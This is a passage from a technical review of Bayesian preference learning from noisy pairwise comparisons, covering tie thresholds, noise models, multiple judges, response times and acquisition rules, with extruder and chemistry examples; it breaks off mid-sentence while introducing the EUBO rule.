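Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt (2018), in *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization*, combined a Gaussian process with Rao and Kupper's model. Their motivating case is a driverless car whose passengers report whether one configuration of the motion planner is more comfortable than another, less comfortable or equivalent. The method infers the utilities and lengthscales, but the user has to supply the tie parameter. In ten simulated runs per test function, the method's search rule beat random search and a purely exploratory rule, whether the simulated user could discern differences of 0.001 or only those above 0.1. The paper suggests that the method may therefore suit people with less than expert discernment. However, the simulated users applied a fixed threshold for ties and never made a mistake, so the test does not show how well the method works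 when answers are noisy or the tie parameter is wrong for the person.

The paper also approximates the posterior by treating the utility of each option as independent of the others. Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, call this approximation crude. The approximation discards the correlations that the answers create, such as the knowledge that one product is better than another when the utilities of both are uncertain.

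Nguyen and colleagues keep the correlations and learn the threshold. They assume that the error in each perceived utility follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors is logistic, so for pairs their model coincides with Rao and Kupper's. Its advantage over a normal error is that it extends easily to larger sets. The probability that x beats every rival in a set by at least the threshold is

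exp(f(x)) / (exp(f(x)) + Σ exp(f(x′) + γ)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. The scale of the Gumbel noise is fixed, with a standard deviation of about 1.28, and the fit chooses γ, the lengthscales and the prior variance together. The model therefore learns how large the utilities are relative to the noise.

In the experiments, the method was told only that two options were tied when their utilities differed by less than the threshold, while two older methods were always told which option was better. The method still outperformed both on three test functions, a set of images and a set of sushi ratings. However, the methods chose their questions differently, so the result does not show how much learning the threshold helped. It also does not show how accurately the fit recovers γ.

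### How the extruder model fits everything at once

Erarslan and colleagues start from a Gaussian process whose kernel has a separate lengthscale for each machine setting, because quality may change quickly with temperature and slowly with screw speed. They fix its prior variance at 10 and σ at 0.04. The lengthscales, the threshold γ and the constant prior mean remain free. (The answers contain no information about the prior mean, since only gaps matter. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs to zero for this reason.)

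The variational fit looks for a Gaussian distribution q over the utilities of the products made so far. With 30 products, q has 30 means and 465 numbers that describe variances and correlations. The fit adjusts q and the free parameters to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log P(answers | f)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The expectation is high when utilities drawn from q make the recorded answers probable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior, and penalising it limits how much the fit will change f to explain a few answers. The ELBO never exceeds the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the answers averaged over all utility functions in the prior. Raising the ELBO therefore brings q closer to the true posterior and favours lengthscales and thresholds that explain the answers well.

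The expectation has no simple formula, so the program draws 50 sets of utilities from q and averages their log-likelihoods. It adds 0.00001 to every probability before taking the logarithm so that a near-impossible answer doesn't produce an enormous penalty. The standard gradient method Adam then changes all the free numbers slightly in the direction that raises the ELBO. Adam repeats this 2,000 times, and the program keeps the best version. The program reruns the whole fit after each new answer.

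To see how answers affect γ, suppose one pair has a gap of 0.08 and the fit raises γ from 0.04 to 0.08. If the person answered "the same", the probability of that answer rises from 22% to 50%, which adds 0.80 to the log-likelihood. If they answered "better", its probability falls from 76% to 50%, which subtracts 0.42. Two "better" answers at this gap are therefore enough to offset the gain from one "the same". The fit can also account for a "the same" answer by moving the two utilities closer together. The prior and the other answers determine how much f and γ each change.

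The fitted model has a distribution over f but only a single best value for γ and for each lengthscale, so its predictions ignore the possibility that γ is wrong. The Gaussian form of q is a further approximation. For forced choices under the probit link, Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process and can be sampled efficiently. They consider such samples more accurate than Gaussian approximations, including variational ones.

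### The signal-to-noise ratio that comes with the fixed values

Scale invariance requires the modeller to fix one number. Erarslan and colleagues fix two, the prior variance and σ, and so make an assumption about how noisy the operator's answers are. The prior standard deviation of f is √10 (about 3.16), or 79 times σ. Under this prior, an operator forced to choose between products from two very different settings would pick the worse one only about once in 250 comparisons. If the operator could also answer "the same", with γ = 0.04, they would do so in 0.7% of such comparisons, whereas the real operators did so in 7% to 14% of theirs.

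Long lengthscales can make up for much of this. Two settings a tenth of a lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.995, and their utilities typically differ by about 0.32 instead of 4.5, so a fit with very long lengthscales can represent small differences in utility even though the prior variance is large. But the lengthscales then have to represent both how smooth the curve is and how much it varies. Very long lengthscales also favour nearly straight curves, which is an odd assumption about a product whose best settings may lie in the middle of the range.

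The authors found that setting σ to a quarter or four times its default barely changed the quality of the final recommendation. The ratio of prior standard deviation to noise was then about 316 or 20 respectively, so even in the noisiest version they assumed an operator who rarely confuses very different settings. One could learn the ratio by fixing σ and fitting the prior variance, as Nguyen and colleagues do. With 30 answers that estimate would also be uncertain, so there is a case for fixing the ratio, provided the value is plausible for the person.

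### Errors that stay with the product

The likelihoods so far multiply the probabilities of the separate answers, which assumes that the person's errors are independent between comparisons. Sometimes the error belongs to the option instead, so every comparison involving that option shares it. For example, an extruder batch that comes out better than its settings usually produce has an advantage over both the previous batch and the next one. If three settings are equally good, the middle batch wins both of its comparisons a quarter of the time when the errors are independent, but a third of the time when each batch carries one error throughout.

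Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated the second case with 16 temperatures. They gave each temperature a single random error with σ = 0.1 and generated 80 comparisons, an average of ten per temperature. A probit model with new errors for every comparison fitted the fixed errors as features of the utility curve, with too much confidence. A model with one error per temperature avoided this. The extruder model assumes no random variation in production, so in principle it makes the same mistake. The effect is probably smaller there because each product appears in at most two comparisons.

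### What the extrusion trial says about γ

The fitted thresholds of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 are each based on 29 comparisons, and the operators answered "the same" in only two to four of each 29. Erarslan and colleagues describe these values as consistent across the three operators, who differed in experience.

The fit uses one σ and one γ for all the answers, although the three operators did not give them all under the same conditions. They judged the first 15 products, which a fourth operator had made and frozen, after reheating, and the later ones fresh from the machine. Reheating may blur differences between products. They were told to answer "the same" if they could not distinguish two products or found them equally good. If a recommended setting seemed likely to block the extruder or yield clearly flawed material, they stopped the run and marked the new product as not preferred, which required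 no fine discrimination.

Even under uniform conditions, so few "the same" answers would leave γ poorly determined. Suppose an operator gives three in 29 comparisons, or 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 2% to 27%. When most gaps are much larger than the threshold, this share is roughly proportional to γ, so an estimate of γ = 0.04 is compatible with values from about 0.009 to 0.11. At the lower end the operator would call two equally good products "the same" 12% of the time, and at the upper end 94%. This calculation treats the utility gaps as known, but the fit has to infer them from the same 29 comparisons.

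All three fitted thresholds lie well inside this range. Their similarity is not strong evidence of a common threshold, because the three fits use the same σ and prior variance and similar numbers of "the same" answers.

A more direct method would be to present pairs of identical products without telling the operator. Every pair is a true tie, so the share of "the same" answers depends only on γ/σ. If an operator said "the same" for five pairs out of ten, the 95% interval for γ/σ would run from about 0.3 to 1.9. That is an improvement, but the ten pairs would take up a third of the operator's questions and would not help to find better settings.

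## Extra evidence that separates noise from utility

Most of the models so far use one σ for every option. Input-dependent noise brings back Thurstone's separate σ(x) for each option, and with independent errors the probit link becomes

P(x beats x′) = Φ((f(x) − f(x′)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(x′)²)).

A weak preference and an unreliable judge can produce the same win rate, because doubling both the utility gap between two options and the noise in the judge's answers leaves that rate unchanged. Repeating the comparison only gives a more precise estimate of the rate.

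Comparisons with other options give limited help in separating noise from utility. Suppose a chemist prefers molecule B to A 76% of the time, C to B 76% of the time and C to A 92% of the time. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C with a constant σ of 1 reproduce these rates, but so do utilities of 0, 1.34 and 3.16 with noise levels of 1, 1.62 and 2. Once the modeller has fixed the zero and the scale of f, three options have four unknowns but only three win rates. The win rates outnumber the unknowns only when there are five or more options, and measuring each rate takes many answers.

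Under the probit link, noise never changes which option wins more than half of the time, so a wrong noise map cannot reverse a well-measured preference. It can, however, distort the estimated differences in utility, and therefore the predictions for untried options. If the chemist answers almost at random about unfamiliar molecules, a model that assumes constant noise will estimate that these molecules are about equally good, and the optimiser may stop searching among them for a better one.

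Another kind of evidence can separate noise from utility, just as it can reveal the threshold that forced choice hides. It can come from what users know about their own expertise, from several judges, or from the time people take to answer.

### Anchors

Sinaga and colleagues ask the user, before the search begins, to name a few examples they can judge reliably. These examples are called anchors. A kernel density estimate then places a bump on each anchor and averages the bumps:

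q(x) = (1/n) Σ h^(−d) k(‖x − xᵢ‖/h).

Here n is the number of anchors xᵢ, d is the number of dimensions, k is the shape of the bump and h is its width. The program chooses the width that best predicts each anchor from the others. The noise variance is

σ²(x) = a·exp(−q(x)),

so it equals a far from all anchors and is smaller where anchors are dense.

The map depends only on the anchors, so it cannot be confused with f during fitting, but the user's answers cannot correct it either. If the chemist is overconfident about familiar molecules, the model stays overconfident too.

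Anchors also show where judgements are reliable but not how reliable they are. The experiments fix a at 1, and the proofs assume q lies between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the noise can then fall by at most 39%, so the model cannot represent a chemist whose noise is ten times smaller for familiar molecules.

### A flaw in the logistic version

The paper uses the noise map in two link functions. The probit version is the formula at the start of this section. The logistic version divides each utility by its own noise level, λ(x) = a·exp(−q(x)):

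P(x beats x′) = exp(f(x)/λ(x)) / (exp(f(x)/λ(x)) + exp(f(x′)/λ(x′))).

Suppose two molecules both have utility 1, and the familiar one has noise level 1 while the unfamiliar one has noise level 2. A person should choose each half of the time, but the formula gives the familiar molecule a 62% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if both utilities are 2 and falls to 38% if both are −1. Adding a constant to f therefore changes the predicted answers, although it should make no difference when people only compare options. In effect, the formula implies that people favour familiar options when utilities are positive and unfamiliar ones when they are negative.

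The probit version avoids this because it subtracts the utilities before dividing by the noise, so equal utilities always give 50%. Dividing the utility difference by a noise level shared by both options would fix the logistic version in the same way.

### Searching where the user is reliable

Sinaga and colleagues then change the acquisition rule so that it avoids noisy comparisons. They adapt three standard rules:

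- ANPEI starts from expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best option so far, and subtracts a penalty for noise.
- RAHBO scores a candidate by its posterior mean plus twice its posterior standard deviation, minus ten times its noise variance.
- RAEUBO scores a whole pair by the expected value of its better member, where the value of an option is f(x) − 10λ(x). It uses the logistic link, so it inherits the flaw described above.

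A weight of ten penalises noise variance heavily. For example, two molecules might have the same posterior standard deviation, one with mean 1.5 and noise variance 0.9, the other with mean 0.8 and noise variance 0.8. RAHBO would rank the second higher, because a difference of 0.1 in noise variance outweighs 0.7 in expected utility.

The main experiments used two artificial test functions (Hartmann in three and four dimensions) and a set of 100 kinds of sushi turned into a continuous four-dimensional problem. Each method ran 30 times. The researchers deliberately placed the anchors for the artificial functions away from the optimum. They used 13 representative types of sushi as anchors for the sushi problem, and 12 candies that contain chocolate for a further test on 85 candies.

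The primary measure was f(x) − 10n(x), where f(x) is the utility of the recommended option and n(x) is its estimated noise. The new rules give noise the same weight, so methods that penalise noise have a built-in advantage on this measure. The new rules improved on the standard ones for both Hartmann functions. RAEUBO did best on the sushi problem, and RAHBO came second.

The new rules do less well on utility alone. The paper calls them competitive, but the standard rules generally rank higher on utility in the main experiments. The exception is RAHBO on the three-dimensional Hartmann function. On the candies, ANPEI and RAHBO beat the standard rules on both measures, but RAEUBO did not. The paper describes its measure as a complement to utility, useful when similar options differ in how hard they are to judge. A laboratory that wants the best extruder settings has little reason to accept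 a worse product because an operator finds it easier to assess.

The search was faster with more anchors and with anchors closer to the optimum. This gain may not come from a better noise map. The penalty draws the search towards the anchors, so anchors near the optimum help even if the user's noise is constant. A test with live users would also have to check whether people are more consistent near the examples they name.

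RAEUBO is also slow. It took about nine minutes per question on the sushi problem, compared with four for the standard rule it extends and 45 seconds for RAHBO.

The method performs worse as the number of dimensions grows. On the six-dimensional Ackley function, only RAEUBO remained clearly competitive. One reason is that anchors become sparse. The paper's bound on the mean squared error of the noise map shrinks as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of anchors, d is the number of dimensions and β here measures how smooth the density of anchors is. With β = 2, reducing the bound tenfold takes 18 times as many anchors in one dimension, 56 times as many in three and 316 times as many in six.

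The formula also makes the noise variance differ less between points as the dimension d grows. If the bump has height 1 and h is 1.5, which is within the range the experiments allowed, q(x) can be at most 1.5^(−d). The lowest possible noise variance is 0.51 in one dimension, 0.74 in three and 0.92 in six, compared with 1 far from any anchor. In six dimensions, the model is therefore close to one with constant noise.

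### Repeated questions and several judges

When a person reverses an answer on being asked again, the meaning of the reversal depends on the utility gap between the two options. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which concerns language models that act as judges, treats a reversal on a near-tie as expected noise and a reversal on a clear pair as strong evidence of error. Under the logistic link with β = 1, two answers to the same question will differ 50% of the time if the gap is 0.1, but 3.5% of the time if it is 4. A raw count of reversals therefore depends more on how many close pairs the judge saw than on how reliable the judge is.

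Using reversals properly requires knowing the utility gaps from another source, and other judges can provide them. Suppose two people with the same tastes each judge the same three pairs many times, and the gaps are 1, 2 and 3.

| Gap | Judge with β = 1 | Judge with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% correct | 62% correct |
| 2 | 88% correct | 73% correct |
| 3 | 95% correct | 82% correct |

An analyst who saw only the second judge's answers and assumed β = 1 would infer utility gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With both sets of answers, the analyst can see that the second judge is half as sensitive as the first on every pair. Because the judges share the same utilities but each has their own sensitivity, the analyst can separate the utilities from the sensitivities, up to a common scale.

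*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces models of this kind to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for estimating the reliability of annotators from repeated labels. Later models also accounted for the difficulty of each item, and in 2013 Chen and colleagues extended the approach to pairwise comparisons with a model called Crowd-BT.

Crowd-BT treats an unreliable judge as sometimes reporting the opposite of the answer the Bradley–Terry model would produce. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this assumption suits careless or hostile crowd workers but not language models, which rarely give the opposite answer and vary mainly in how well they detect small differences. It instead gives each judge a sensitivity, as in the table.

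The two descriptions differ on easy pairs. A judge with β = 0.5 is right 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 88% of the time at a gap of 4. A judge with β = 1 who flips 24% of answers is also right about 62% of the time at a gap of 1, but only 75% of the time at a gap of 4. A model of human judges may need both parameters, since people can misjudge the options and can also press the wrong key.

In either case, the fit estimates the utilities and each judge's reliability together. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between inferring hidden quantities and updating the parameters, using an explicit formula for each update. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares versions based on the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Comparisons from a judge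 with very low estimated precision are almost random, and the model gives them little weight.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* cites work by Qian and colleagues showing that ignoring these differences can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow and centred on biased estimates. But sensitivity models assume that everyone shares the same utilities. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes will disagree with the majority on clear pairs, and the model will treat this as noise and discount their answers.

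Repetition also takes many answers to settle a comparison. If an extruder operator judged one pair ten times and preferred the same product in eight, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate would run from 44% to 97%. This includes 50%, so even ten answers would not establish which product is better. The operator might also remember earlier answers, which would make the repetitions dependent. Learning about judges takes many answers too. Even if an analyst knew that every gap was exactly 2, distinguishing a judge with β = 0.5 from one with β = 1 would take about 45 answers at 5% significance and 80% power.

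Several people could taste the same warm product, which would yield more answers without more production. This is probably the cheapest way to repeat comparisons for the extruder, provided that the tasters want the same thing.

### Why close decisions take longer

Recording response times takes almost no effort. The usual way to relate them to utility is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate equal to the utility gap Δ, with random fluctuations of standard size. The person answers "first" when the evidence reaches an upper boundary b and "second" when it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a higher b.

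Two properties of this process give the formulas. If E is the current evidence, the average of exp(−2ΔE) stays at 1 throughout. When the person answers, E equals b with probability P and −b with probability 1 − P, so

P·exp(−2bΔ) + (1 − P)·exp(2bΔ) = 1, which gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bΔ)).

This is the logistic link with β = 2b. The average evidence also equals Δ times the average time elapsed. At the moment of the answer, the average evidence is b(2P − 1), so

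mean time = b(2P − 1)/Δ = b·tanh(bΔ)/Δ,

which approaches b² as the gap approaches zero. With b = 1 the model predicts the following.

| Gap | Better option chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices hardly distinguish a utility gap of 2 from a gap of 4, but the mean response time halves as the gap grows from 2 to 4. Small gaps are easier to distinguish by choices than by response times. The mean time differs by only 8% between a tie and a gap of 0.5, and the standard deviation of a single time is 0.82 for a tie, so one response time is little help in telling two small gaps apart.

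Slow answers are good evidence against a large gap. A response time t is cosh(bΔ)·exp(−Δ²t/2) times as likely under a gap of Δ as under a tie. With b = 1, a time of 2 is about 15 times as likely under a tie as under a gap of 2. A quick answer is weaker evidence of a large gap, because people sometimes decide close questions quickly by chance. Even the shortest time is at most 3.8 times as likely under a gap of 2 as under a tie.

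In two experiments on manipulation tasks reported in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people chose between two options faster when the modelled difference between them was larger, as expected. The correlations between this difference and response time were −0.54 and −0.59, so the difference accounts for only roughly a third of the variation in response time.

### What response times can separate

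Choices alone reveal only bΔ, the product of a person's caution b and the utility gap Δ. A person with b = 1 and Δ = 1 chooses the better option 88% of the time, and so does a person with b = 2 and Δ = 0.5. The second person takes four times as long to decide on average, so decision times show which of the two is more cautious and which has the stronger preference.

Response times could in principle also help with input-dependent noise, although in the standard model the fluctuations are the same size for every option. Suppose b = 1 and the gap between two unfamiliar molecules is 0.5, but the fluctuations are twice the standard size. The chemist then chooses the better molecule 56% of the time, with a mean time of 0.25. With a gap of 0.125 and standard fluctuations, the chemist also chooses the better one 56% of the time, but the mean time is 1. Noisy judgements are quicker in this model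 because large fluctuations move the evidence to a boundary sooner.

A chemist who knows they are unsure may well wait for more evidence. If they double the boundary when the noise doubles, their choices and response times exactly match those of a person with standard noise and half the utility gap. Response times therefore separate noise from utility only if caution stays the same when the options change.

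### Estimating utility from choices and times

If a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the average choice is tanh(bΔ), and dividing it by the average response time gives Δ/b. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fit utilities to this ratio. For a choice z made in time t, they minimise tg²/2 − zg, where g is the ratio that the utility model predicts. They prove that, when utility is linear and b is known, the error in the estimated gaps falls in proportion to 1/n for n answers.

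The method was tested on people choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. For each person, the model was fitted to 100 choices and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%. It predicted better than a model fitted to choices alone, and it estimated people to be more patient than that model did. Besides drift-diffusion, the framework covers race models, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first to reach its threshold wins.

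Often an algorithm sees each pair only once, so it has to predict the mean time t(X) for a pair X from other pairs, and errors in that prediction contaminate the utilities. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem in two stages. They first fit a rough estimate r₀(X) of the gap and a prediction t(X) of the mean time. With b = 1, they then choose the final estimate r(X) to minimise the average of

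(Y − (T − t(X))·r₀(X) − r(X)·t(X))²,

where Y is the choice, +1 or −1, and T is the recorded time. The middle term corrects for the difference between the actual and the predicted time. As a result, small errors in the first stage affect the final estimate only through their squares and products.

The variance formulas show when response times are useful. In the simplest case, every question has the same gap Δ and b = 1. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to cosh²(Δ) with choices alone and to Δ/tanh(Δ) with response times added. To reach the same precision, fitting to choices alone requires the following multiples of the data.

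| Gap | Answers needed from choices alone, relative to choices with times |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 6.8 times |
| 4 | 186 times |

The gain is very large for obvious preferences and small for near-ties. The extra evidence is therefore more useful early in a search, when the optimiser has to learn the general shape of f from a few answers about very unequal options. It helps less later, when the remaining candidates are all good and the optimiser has to tell them apart.

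Sawarni and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly generated neural networks as the true utility, 2,000 pairs, and boundaries from 0.5 to 2.5. Adding response times reduced the mean squared error by 29% at the lowest boundary and by 50% at the highest. The regret from choosing between new pairs fell less, by 15% and 18%, because choosing well only requires ranking the options correctly. The method also beat fitting to choices alone on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of pairs of generated images. There, too, they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows how much response times help if that model is true.

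### Anonymous judges with different tastes

Response times can also reveal a group's average preference when answers are anonymous. Suppose that 90% of people slightly prefer the second option, with a gap of −0.5, and 10% strongly prefer the first, with a gap of 5. The average gap is +0.05. With b = 1, however, the first option wins only 34% of the votes, and a logistic model fitted to those votes gives a gap of −0.33. Response times add the missing information, because the minority's fast answers show that its preference is strong.

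*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) weights each choice by a function of its response time so that the weighted average equals the average gap. The weights depend on b, which the method estimates from the fastest answers. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but it needs only one answer from each person. In simulations, its error kept falling as more answers were added, while the error of the choice-only estimate levelled off.

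Another test used 13,793 choices between sooner and later payments by 98 people. The target was the average of 98 separate fits, one per person, and the methods had to recover its direction from anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the new estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the logistic fit. That is an error of about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. The gain was consistent but small, and the logistic fit already worked well without response times.

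*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a similar result for models that adapt to a new type of person from a few example comparisons. Choices alone are not always enough for this adaptation, but adding response times makes it possible, again under the drift-diffusion model.

### Ranking answers by speed

These estimators use the exact response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of comparable answers, such as those by one annotator. If an annotator chose A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3, the method assumes that the first preference is probably stronger. It does not compare either time with those of faster or slower annotators.

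Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and appends a dummy entry with a gap of zero, where a real comparison's gap is the winner's utility minus the loser's. It then fits the utilities to make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next entry with probability proportional to exp(gap). The fit favours positive gaps because every real comparison ranks above the dummy, and larger gaps for faster answers because they rank higher. With a single comparison in the group, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

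In simulations where groups of answers differed in speed, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. A regression that assumed an exact formula for response times and no differences in speed between groups did worse than a model that ignored response times.

Real response times did not improve the reward models that Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared responses by language models, with four workers per pair. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, assess several qualities and write justifications, so the recorded times probably included much more than the time taken to decide.

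In this dataset, agreement among the four workers was a better signal than either their speed or the strength of preference they stated, but it required four people to judge every pair. When the method ranked pairs by agreement instead of speed, it scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the Bradley–Terry model on a separate test, RewardBench 2, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

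### What else a response time measures

Besides the decision itself, a recorded time includes reading or tasting both options beforehand and pressing a key afterwards. Psychologists call this extra part the non-decision time. Ignoring it shrinks the estimated gaps, and large gaps shrink most. With b = 1 and an unnoticed delay of 0.5, the ratio of average choice to average time is 0.98 for a gap of 2 and 0.32 for a gap of 0.5.

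A constant delay is manageable. Echenique and colleagues (2026) show that it ruins their basic estimate of b, but they give a corrected version that also estimates the delay. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their method is only slightly sensitive to a small error in an assumed delay. Delays that vary with the question are harder to handle. In language tasks, for example, long responses take longer to read. Echenique and colleagues suggest including features such as length in the utility model, while ResponseRank groups the MultiPref answers by length.

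Distraction is more damaging, because under the drift-diffusion model a very slow answer is strong evidence of a tie. If someone checks their phone during an easy question with a gap of 2 and takes 4 time units to answer, that time is about 800 times as likely under a tie as under the true gap. Sawarni and colleagues cap long times in part of their analysis, which limits the effect of any one answer. Ranking the times within a group also limits it, since a slow answer can only come last, however long it took.

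People also differ in speed and caution. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* by modelling each person separately. They set the rate of answering to exp(c₁|Δ| + c₂), where c₁ describes how strongly the gap affects the person's speed and c₂ describes their usual pace. They also tracked the eyes of 30 people choosing mobile phone contracts, on the assumption that people look longer at the features they care about. Models that used both response times and eye tracking agreed better with the participants' actual preferences. An optimiser could multiply a time model like this into the likelihood of each answer, but it would then have to learn two more parameters from the same few dozen questions.

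No such adjustment is available when answers are anonymous. If people have different boundaries, the basic boundary estimate in the 2026 paper converges to the lowest boundary in the group, because only the fastest answers influence it. A few hasty people can therefore determine the value of b that the method applies to everyone.

Response times would probably add little for the extruder, because the operator spends minutes assessing a product, mostly handling and chewing it. The method is better suited to comparing two images on a screen, where the person can see both options at once and only has to choose.

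## Choosing the next comparison when answers are noisy

Choosing the question whose answer the model is least able to predict can produce comparisons that people cannot answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the question that splits the range in half is whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. One error-free answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can see such a small difference in speed.

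Bıyık and colleagues instead measure how much an answer would reveal, using entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The information that an answer gives about f is

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | f).

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if f were known, which comes from noise in the person's answers. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are close to 1 bit and almost cancel. If one option is obviously better, both terms are close to 0. A good question is one whose answer the model cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

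An earlier rule in robotics, volume removal, selects the question expected to eliminate the most candidate utility functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to choose between two identical options is optimal under this rule, although the answer provides no information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that selecting questions by their expected information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in every test environment, whether or not people could answer "about equal".

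Choosing the most informative comparisons also avoids noisy ones, but only because their answers reveal less. Sinaga and colleagues' anchor-based rules penalise the noisy options themselves.

### A rule for three possible answers

Erarslan and colleagues apply the same idea to answers of "better", "the same" and "worse". They measure information about f*, the highest utility that any setting can reach, because learning which of two poor products is worse does little for the search. The previous product is one side of every comparison, so the rule scores only the new setting x:

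α(x) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | f*).

For the first term, the program draws 1,000 pairs of utilities for the new and the previous product from the posterior. It uses the fitted γ to turn each pair into three answer probabilities, averages each probability over the 1,000 pairs, and computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

The second term requires a distribution for f*, which has no simple formula. The program estimates its quartiles from posterior samples and fits a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many values:

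P(f* ≤ y) = exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)).

The scale b is the distance between the first and third quartiles divided by 1.57, and the location a is the median minus 0.37b. Quartiles of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 give b = 0.25 and a = 0.91. The program then draws 25,000 values of f* from this curve and groups them into 20 bins. For the midpoint of each bin, it draws another 1,000 pairs of utilities and discards every pair in which either utility exceeds the midpoint, a step called truncation. It computes new answer probabilities and a new entropy from the remaining pairs. Finally, it averages the 20 entropies, weighting each by its bin's share of the 25,000 draws.

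Suppose σ and γ are both 0.04, the previous product's utility is known exactly, and the new product is equally likely to be 0.08 better or 0.08 worse. The predicted answers are then 39% "better", 22% "the same" and 39% "worse", with an entropy of 1.54 bits. If f* is only just above the previous product's utility, truncation removes the better case and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. If f* is much higher, truncation removes nothing and the entropy stays at 1.54 bits. When these two values of f* are equally likely, the average entropy is 1.21 bits, so the setting scores 1.54 − 1.21 = 0.33 bits. A high f* should also make the better case more likely, but truncation doesn't account for this.

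Finding the setting with the highest score takes another small optimisation, which evaluates α 35 times. A round took about five minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the extruder takes to make a product.

### Gaps near the threshold

Erarslan and colleagues argue that α approaches zero when the gap is far below γ, because the answer will be "the same", or far above γ, because the answer will be "better". The rule therefore favours gaps near γ, where a small difference in utility can change the answer.

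The strength of this effect depends on the noise. Suppose γ = 0.04 and the model leaves two equally likely values for a gap, 0.02 above and 0.02 below its expected value. The table shows how many bits one answer provides about which value is right.

| Expected gap | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With little noise, a question at the threshold is worth more than seven times as much as one about an expected tie. At the noise level in the paper's simulations, σ = 0.04, the two are worth about the same because noise blurs the boundary between "the same" and "better". The paper's explanation therefore fits a person whose noise is small compared with their threshold. For a noisier person, an expected tie is a bad question only if the model is also nearly certain of the tie, as it would be for two almost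 identical settings.

### Is it enough to put the threshold in the fitted model?

An optimiser could fit both γ and f but choose questions by a simpler rule that ignores γ. Erarslan and colleagues tested this by keeping the fitted model, or surrogate, and replacing only the acquisition rule. One replacement was the upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the setting with the highest posterior mean plus two standard deviations. The other, consecutive UCB, applies the same formula to the difference in f between the new setting and the previous one. Subtracting the previous setting's mean does not change which setting scores highest, so the two rules differ only in how they measure uncertainty.

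The simulated judge had γ = 0.04. The table gives the inference regret after 30 rounds, averaged over 30 runs, and the ordinal accuracy, which is the share of random pairs of settings that the fitted model ranks correctly.

| Test function | UCB | Consecutive UCB | Information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.047, 54% | 0.039, 65% | 0.020, 90% |
| Six-Hump Camelback | 0.018, 54% | 0.016, 68% | 0.009, 84% |
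| Bohachevsky | 0.008, 69% | 0.004, 78% | 0.001, 99% |

The paper concludes that γ should influence the choice of questions as well as the fit. The information rule clearly did better, but the test does not isolate the effect of γ. The UCB rules, with or without a threshold, look for settings that may be good and do not account for how much an answer would reveal. Two of plain UCB's ordinal accuracies are barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it explored too little of the space. EUBO, a rule described below, had lower mean regret than plain UCB on all three functions, despite receiving only forced choices and using a model with no threshold. A cleaner test would keep the information rule and set γ to zero only when scoring questions.

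### Valuing a pair by its better member

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, aim at the final recommendation instead of at information. Their rule, EUBO, stands for the expected utility of the best option:

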